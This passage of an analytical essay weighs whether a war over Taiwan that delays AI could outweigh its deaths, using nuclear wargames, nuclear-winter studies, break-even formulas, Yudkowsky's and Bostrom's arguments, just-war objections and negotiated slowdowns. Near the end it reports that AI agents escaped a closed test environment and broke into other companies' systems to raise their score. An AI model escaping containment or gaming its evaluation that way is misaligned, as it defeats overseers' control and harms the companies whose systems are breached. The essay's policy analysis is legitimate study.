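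Three games ended in attacks on cities that killed hundreds of millions. In one, China fired about 50 nuclear weapons at American ships, and the United States responded with conventional attacks on China's early-warning systems. China issued a 24-hour ultimatum, got no answer and launched a full attack on the United States, which responded with a full attack of its own. Whenever one side attacked cities in these games, the other did the same.

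The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* is more optimistic about escalation. Its exercise, set in 2030, suggested that a nuclear conflict could stay below a large exchange, though it might be long and indecisive. CSIS's results are partly consistent with this: five of the eight games with destructive nuclear use stopped short of a general exchange. But the other three did not, so escalation was hardly under control, and the five include the game in which an American strike killed tens of millions.

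### The dispute over nuclear winter

Famine could kill many more people than the explosions. Burning cities might send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years, which would cool the surface and ruin harvests. Burr (2023) mentions a projection of 5 billion deaths, which seems to come from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. They took estimates of the soot from several possible wars, used a climate model to work out the cooling, and calculated how much food the world could still produce.

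| Weapons exploded over cities | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons each | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons each | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons each | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the third describes one between the United States and Russia. The study has no row for the United States and China. In CSIS's games, the two countries have a combined total of about 2,400 nuclear warheads in 2028. An all-out war would fall between the second and third rows if most of those warheads hit cities, but many would probably hit missile silos instead and start fewer fires. A few dozen weapons used in rural Taiwan would produce much less soot than even the war in the first row.

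Scientists disagree most about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire from one weapon and found that most of the soot stayed low, where rain would soon wash it out. Robock and others objected that the simulation used a suburban area with too little to burn and ended too early. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the amount depends heavily on how much fuel the burning area contains. Huge wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further, as the theory of nuclear winter predicts. But they produced far less soot than the wars in the table would.

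How many people would die from lost harvests is also uncertain. Xia and colleagues estimate deaths by assuming that countries stop trading food and that what is left is divided so that some people get enough and everyone else gets nothing. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014) that people could survive on foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and seaweed. Producing and distributing these foods would require working factories, transport and governments, which a war between the United States and China might destroy in the countries best able to organize the effort.

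Even without a nuclear winter, the collapse of several large economies could cause famine, because farms need fuel, fertilizer and spare parts, and many countries rely on imported grain. Smoke from a global nuclear war could also destroy most of the ozone layer, which would take about a decade to recover, according to one simulation in NTI's *Nuclear Effects Reading List August 2022* (2022). Famine after an all-out war could therefore kill billions of people, but no existing model can estimate how likely that is.

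The table lists the scenarios from least to most severe. Confidence means confidence in the size of the loss if the event happens. The nuclear deaths are in addition to those from the conventional fighting.

| Scenario | Deaths | Economic loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited sabotage, without war | None to dozens | Up to tens of billions of dollars for each large site destroyed | Fairly high, if it stays limited |
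| Blockade of Taiwan with naval clashes | Hundreds to thousands | About $5.9 trillion if it lasts a year | Low for deaths, moderate for the economy |
| Conventional war of about three weeks | At least 14,000, without civilians | Probably several trillion dollars | Moderate for troops |
| Conventional war of several months | 130,000 to 210,000 | $10.6 trillion in the first year | Low for deaths, moderate for the economy |
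| Economic shock in poorer countries after a major war | 65,000 to 290,000 infants in the first year | Part of the $10.6 trillion | Low |
| Nuclear attacks on forces in Taiwan | 86,000 to 388,000 more | More than a conventional war, with no good estimate | Low |
| Large nuclear attack on China's nuclear forces, with retaliation | Tens of millions | No good estimate | Low |
| Nuclear attacks on American and Chinese cities | Hundreds of millions directly, possibly billions from famine | Collapse of much of the world economy | Moderate for direct deaths, very low for famine |

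## Whether the delay could be worth the cost

An earthquake that closed Taiwan's chip plants for years would delay AI much as a war would. Someone could believe that the delay did more good than harm and still think it monstrous to set off the earthquake on purpose. Whether a war would leave the world better off is likewise a separate question from whether anyone may bring one about for that reason. The first question matters even to people who would never start a war, because the answer could strengthen or weaken the ordinary reasons for preventing one.

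### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known argument for risking war to delay AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article in *TIME* magazine, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for armed forces. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on training compute as methods improved. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, because he expects AI built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone.

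This is not a proposal to start a great-power war. It begins with an agreement, and it asks the United States to show China that it is not seeking an advantage. But the same reasoning would favour a war that delayed AI if three premises were true:

1. Without a delay, AI will probably kill everyone.
2. The delay would make that much less likely.
3. Nothing gentler would buy the same time.

Yudkowsky thinks that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and he dismissed a six-month moratorium as far too short. If a war over Taiwan froze chip supply for four years, it might delay AI by two or three years. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism should expect such a war to postpone the catastrophe without preventing it, unless a lasting ban followed. A few years would help more if the problem is easier than he believes, but then the danger is probably smaller too, and there is less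 reason to accept a war.

### The break-even point for people now alive

A simple calculation shows how much safer a war would have to make AI. It counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive and treats every death as equally bad. The war saves lives on balance if

*r − w > (D + L) / N*,

where *r* is the amount by which the extra time lowers the risk of extinction from AI, and *w* is the amount by which the war raises that risk in other ways. *D* is the expected number of war deaths, *L* is the number of people who die because AI's benefits arrive late, and *N* is 8.3 billion. The table leaves out *w* and *L* for the moment.

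| War | Expected deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional war that kills 250,000 people | 250,000 | 0.003 percentage points |
| War with a 5% chance of killing a billion | 50 million | 0.6 points |
| War that certainly kills a billion | 1 billion | 12 points |

The 12-point threshold would be too high for someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone, because on that view many of the war's victims would have died anyway. If the risk from AI without the war is *p*, the exact threshold is (1 − *p*) × *D* / (*N* − *D*). For a war that kills a billion people, that gives 11 points if *p* is 20%, 3.4 points if it is 75%, and 0.14 points if it is 99%. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the *TIME* article, one commenter put Yudkowsky's own estimate above 99% and called the plan reasonable on that assumption but "absolutely insane" for anyone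 who puts the risk below 20%.

A conventional war would need to lower the risk from AI by only a few thousandths of a percentage point to break even in expected lives. Nobody can forecast that risk to within even a whole percentage point, so no forecaster could tell a war that broke even from one that raised the risk by 0.003 points and doubled the expected loss of life. Counted this way, the outcome of a conventional war depends almost entirely on how the war affects AI rather than on how many people it kills.

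### The lives that earlier AI might save

About 62 million people die each year. Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so people would die during a delay who could have been saved. In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy unless the chance of its killing everyone exceeded 97%. This result depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, that threshold would fall to 33%.

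During a three-year delay, about 186 million people would die of all causes. Suppose that AI would have saved 100 million of them if it had arrived on time, allowing for the years that new treatments take to reach patients and for the chance that AI goes wrong. Those 100 million deaths are 400 times the toll of the conventional war in the table. Counting them raises every threshold by 1.2 percentage points, so the conventional war would have to cut the risk from AI by 1.2 points instead of 0.003. A peaceful delay of the same length would lead to the same 100 million deaths.

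Bostrom does not conclude that faster is always better. If safety research steadily lowers the risk, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *p* is the risk at the start, *k* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is 3.2 years. Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary, so the longest waits come in between.

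The best delay may be longer than 3.2 years. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year comes from assuming 40 years of life left and a constant risk of dying. But only about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year. That share will rise as the people now alive grow older, but it is the better figure for a delay of a few years. With it, the formula gives a best delay of 8.6 years. Both results depend on safety research continuing, though. If a war stopped that research, the risk would not fall and the best delay would be zero.

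Delay would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from early superintelligence and the least time to wait for it. A war would harm many of these people both by delaying superintelligence and through the economic shock, which would badly hurt poor countries.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong feared that people would quote Bostrom's paper as a general argument for acceleration, even though it sets aside most moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that the paper examines only one part of ethics, the interests of people now alive. Its argument shows that someone who counts only those people has to count a delay as a harm, even if there is no war.

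### When the war itself changes the risk from AI

The remaining term, *w*, can reverse the answer. The war with a 5% chance of killing a billion people causes 50 million expected deaths, and postponed benefits add another 100 million, for a total of 150 million. If the extra time lowers the risk from AI by two percentage points, it saves 166 million lives in expectation, 16 million more than are lost.

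| Other effect of the war on AI risk | Expected lives saved or lost |
|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 point (*w* = −1) | 99 million saved |
| None (*w* = 0) | 16 million saved |
| Raises it by 1 point (*w* = 1) | 67 million lost |

A war might lower the risk if it frightened governments into a lasting agreement, but it would more likely raise the risk by setting off a secret military race. Even without a race, a year's halt with no safety research adds about a percentage point to the risk in Gan's model.

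AI could also cause disasters without escaping human control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other routes to catastrophe that the calculation above leaves out, including preventive war and a small group using AGI to seize power. A delay gives people more time to prepare for them, but a war would probably put the best AI under tighter military control and make a seizure of power easier.

The two-point benefit is invented, and the true figure could be far larger. If a delay with full safety research cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as in one of Gan's cases, the benefit would far exceed every harm in the table except perhaps that of a war killing billions. The argument for accepting a war is therefore strongest if AI is very dangerous, a few years of research would make it much safer, and that research would continue during the war. But research would be hard to continue in a war that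 had deprived researchers of chips and set their countries against each other.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If those people count, extinction would be a far greater loss, and the deaths of people now alive would be a smaller share of it. Suppose 100 more people would live in the future for each person alive today if humanity survived. The threshold for a war that certainly kills a billion people, with postponed benefits included, would then fall from 13 points to about 0.13. Bostrom's argument for speed would also weaken, because a few years' delay would do little harm to future generations.

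Such totals might seem to make almost any war acceptable if it delayed AI. A nuclear war could leave survivors who rebuild, whereas extinction would be final. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies threats to humanity's long-term future, partly supports this comparison. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he says scientists know of no way that even an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals would lead to extinction, though he expects arsenals to grow.

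But the long-term view makes the side effects of war more important too. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six. Ord thought that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of that risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That is about 1.7 percentage points, which Ord rounded to about one.

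That estimate describes the threat of war over a century, not the effect of a war that has already begun. *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, uses the historical record to estimate a 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2100. If all of Ord's added risk came from wars that actually happened, each would add roughly two to four points. The true figure is probably lower, because rivalry adds some of the risk even without a war, and a short war over Taiwan would be less dangerous than the worst cases. Even so, the harm could cancel a two-point gain from delaying AI.

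80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that a war this century will directly and seriously damage humanity's long-term future. A war could do this without causing extinction. Victors often reshape borders and institutions, and a dictatorship that won a great-power war could use AI surveillance to make its rule very hard to end. The effect could also be good, as when democracy spread after the Second World War, but nobody could count on that in advance. Caring about future generations is therefore a reason to fear both uncontrolled AI and great-power war, and does not by itself favour using war to prevent uncontrolled AI.

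### Delaney's three outcomes

Delaney compares the possible outcomes if China threatens to sabotage American superintelligence, a strategy known as MAIM. The result depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time improves the chance of making AI safe, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one dominated by the United States. Delaney does not put numbers on these values, so the numbers below are invented, on a scale where a safe future under American dominance is worth 100.

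| Outcome | How to value it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage escalates into nuclear war | Value of the world after the war | 20 |
| Sabotage leads to a joint slowdown | Chance of safe AI with more time × value of a shared future | 0.7 × 90 = 63 |
| China does not interfere and the United States races ahead | Chance of safe AI without more time × value of an American-led future | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

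With these values, threats of sabotage are better than an unopposed race as long as the chance of nuclear escalation stays below about 30%. That limit would rise to 88% if racing had only a 25% chance of producing safe AI. If racing had a 65% chance, the threats would not be worth making even with no risk of war. People who disagree about MAIM may therefore agree on how bad nuclear war would be and disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe.

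A limited war over Taiwan falls between Delaney's cases. It would delay AI, but without the agreement that makes the joint slowdown attractive. If the chance of safe AI stayed at 50%, the same as in a race, the war would be worse than racing even without counting the deaths, unless the world after it was a better place to live.

### Objections that do not depend on totals

Many people would reject a war to delay AI even if it were expected to do more good than harm. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but few would extend self-defence to a danger that may appear years later. The philosopher Michael Walzer similarly argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may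 strike first at an enemy that is actively preparing to attack it, but not merely to stop a rival from growing stronger.

One reason for this rule is that everyone can use the same excuse. If the United States is justified in bombing Chinese data centers because Chinese AI might kill everyone, China is justified in bombing American ones, which hold far more compute. Each would also have a reason to strike first.

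Defenders of force can reply that superintelligence differs from an ordinary shift in power. A country can survive the rise of a rival, but an AI could kill everyone, and by the time its attack was plainly imminent it might be too late to stop. This is a serious challenge to a rule designed for armies, but it supports striking a project on the verge of disaster much better than it supports destroying an industry years beforehand.

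Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's proposal breaks the rule. Some compared it to treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which everyone expects governments to enforce. Others pointed out that the airstrike would hit a country that had not joined the agreement and had promised nothing. They said this amounted to preventive war, and that nobody had seriously proposed risking a nuclear exchange over a breach of an arms treaty. The critics have the stronger legal argument, since a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Still, an attack would be easier to justify, and less likely to be necessary, if nearly every country had joined the treaty than if one government acted on its own.

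Critics and defenders also disagree about the lessons of past strikes. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria did not lead to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. That difference matters most for a strike on China or the United States, since both have nuclear weapons.

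A great-power war would kill mostly people who had nothing to do with building AI, including conscripts, residents of Taiwan and infants in poor countries. Most people think it wrong to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others. By the same reasoning, a government that started a war to delay AI would be wrong to sacrifice these people to save others, even if AI might have killed them later.

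Some philosophers think that rules against killing can be broken when the stakes are high enough. Walzer argued that Britain could justify bombing German cities only while a Nazi victory seemed close. He required that the danger be imminent and horrifying, and that there be no other way to counter it. Human extinction would be horrifying, but a war begun years before dangerous AI existed would not be a response to an imminent threat, and a delay of two or three years would offer only a chance of preventing extinction.

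**Acting on uncertain forecasts.** Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical AI disaster more than the nuclear war his policy could cause. That war is hypothetical too, so this objection alone does not settle the matter. A stronger objection is that experts disagree enormously about the risk from AI, and a government could start a war because its advisers happened to be unusually pessimistic.

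This problem gets worse as more governments become able to act alone. Suppose that a war to delay AI would be a mistake, and that each of the nine nuclear-armed states has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding otherwise. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 61%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point about Yudkowsky, arguing that people who know their estimate is far from most experts' estimates should be wary of drastic action, even after allowing for the disagreement.

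There are further reasons for caution in history. In the early Cold War some prominent Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union because they thought a nuclear war was coming anyway, but none has happened. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

Doing nothing also relies on a forecast, and governments cannot wait for certainty about a disaster that nobody would survive. Yudkowsky was also advising governments that would hear from other experts, rather than acting alone. These replies justify taking uncertain warnings seriously, but they support reversible steps much more strongly than they support a war. A government that found it had overestimated the danger could end a pause, but it could not bring back people killed in a war.

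### Buying the time without a war

All this assumes that nothing short of war would work. That looked more plausible in 2023, when few people in the industry publicly favoured slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

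Support for a slowdown had grown partly because of an accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems to get a better score. OpenAI paused training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. In September an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all the leading companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify, alongside government action.

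Gan compares several ways to slow a company down, most of them from the AI Futures Project. These methods differ greatly in what an inspector would have to find out.

| Rule | Example | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause better models | All compute serves customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Reserve compute for other uses | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips, and what safety research it publishes |
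| Delay the use of new models in AI research | Nine months | Which models the researchers use |
| Cap the danger | At most a 1% existential risk per company each month | The risk itself, as outside experts judge it |

The cap on danger targets the risk most directly, but nobody knows how to measure that risk reliably. A pause is easier to define, but inspectors would need access to the data centers, because a chip serving customers looks the same from outside as one training a model.

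Gan also calculates what a company could achieve by delaying development for one year. It would put all its compute into safety research during the delay, then resume development on the old schedule, with its spare compute still going to safety. The chance of losing control would fall from 75% to 8%, and customers would receive 13% less value over five years. This requires safety research to be at least about 70% as productive as in Gan's main case, and nobody has measured how productive it is. A war would leave far less compute for safety research.

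A negotiated slowdown can also be shortened or extended as evidence comes in. In one of Bostrom's models, developers keep testing a finished AI, launch it soon if it passes and wait longer if it fails. After a war, they could not shorten the delay if the tests went well, because replacing the destroyed fabs would take just as long.

In the earlier break-even example, an agreement with about a one-in-four chance of holding would do as well as a war, provided that its failure did no harm. A three-year slowdown that lowered the risk from AI by two percentage points would save 166 million lives in expectation and lose 100 million through postponed benefits, a net gain of 66 million. A war that caused the same slowdown but had a 5% chance of killing a billion people would have a net gain of 16 million, if it had no other effect on AI risk. If the war also raised AI risk by one percentage point,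 even an agreement with a tiny chance of holding would be better.

Bostrom warns, though, that a pause might drive AI work into secret or military programmes, that accusations of cheating might start a conflict, and that enforcement might require a dangerously powerful system of control. Progress could also surge when the pause ended. A leading company that used up its lead testing its AI would avoid many of these problems, but the leads are only months long. Bostrom sees more promise in a short-term agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI sites are idle.

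The American lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up, and Gan cites Dario Amodei's estimate that slowing down could give a year or two for safety work. To match the two or three years of delay that a chip war might bring, China would probably have to slow down too. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says an agreement not to build superintelligence is more plausible than most people assume, because increasingly capable AI will make the danger visible to both governments. This depends on gradual progress, and AI that improves itself could leave governments the least time to respond. Ord thinks an immediate deal on that kind of AI would be harder to reach.

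An agreement might still need the threat of force, as Yudkowsky's does. If enforcement carried a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, the expected death toll would be ten million, and the agreement would have to cut the risk from AI by an extra 0.12 percentage points to offset it. Good inspections would reduce the danger of war by catching violations early and showing when an accusation was false. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favours MAIM, and IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical skills together. Both efforts could begin before the United States and China agree to slow AI development.
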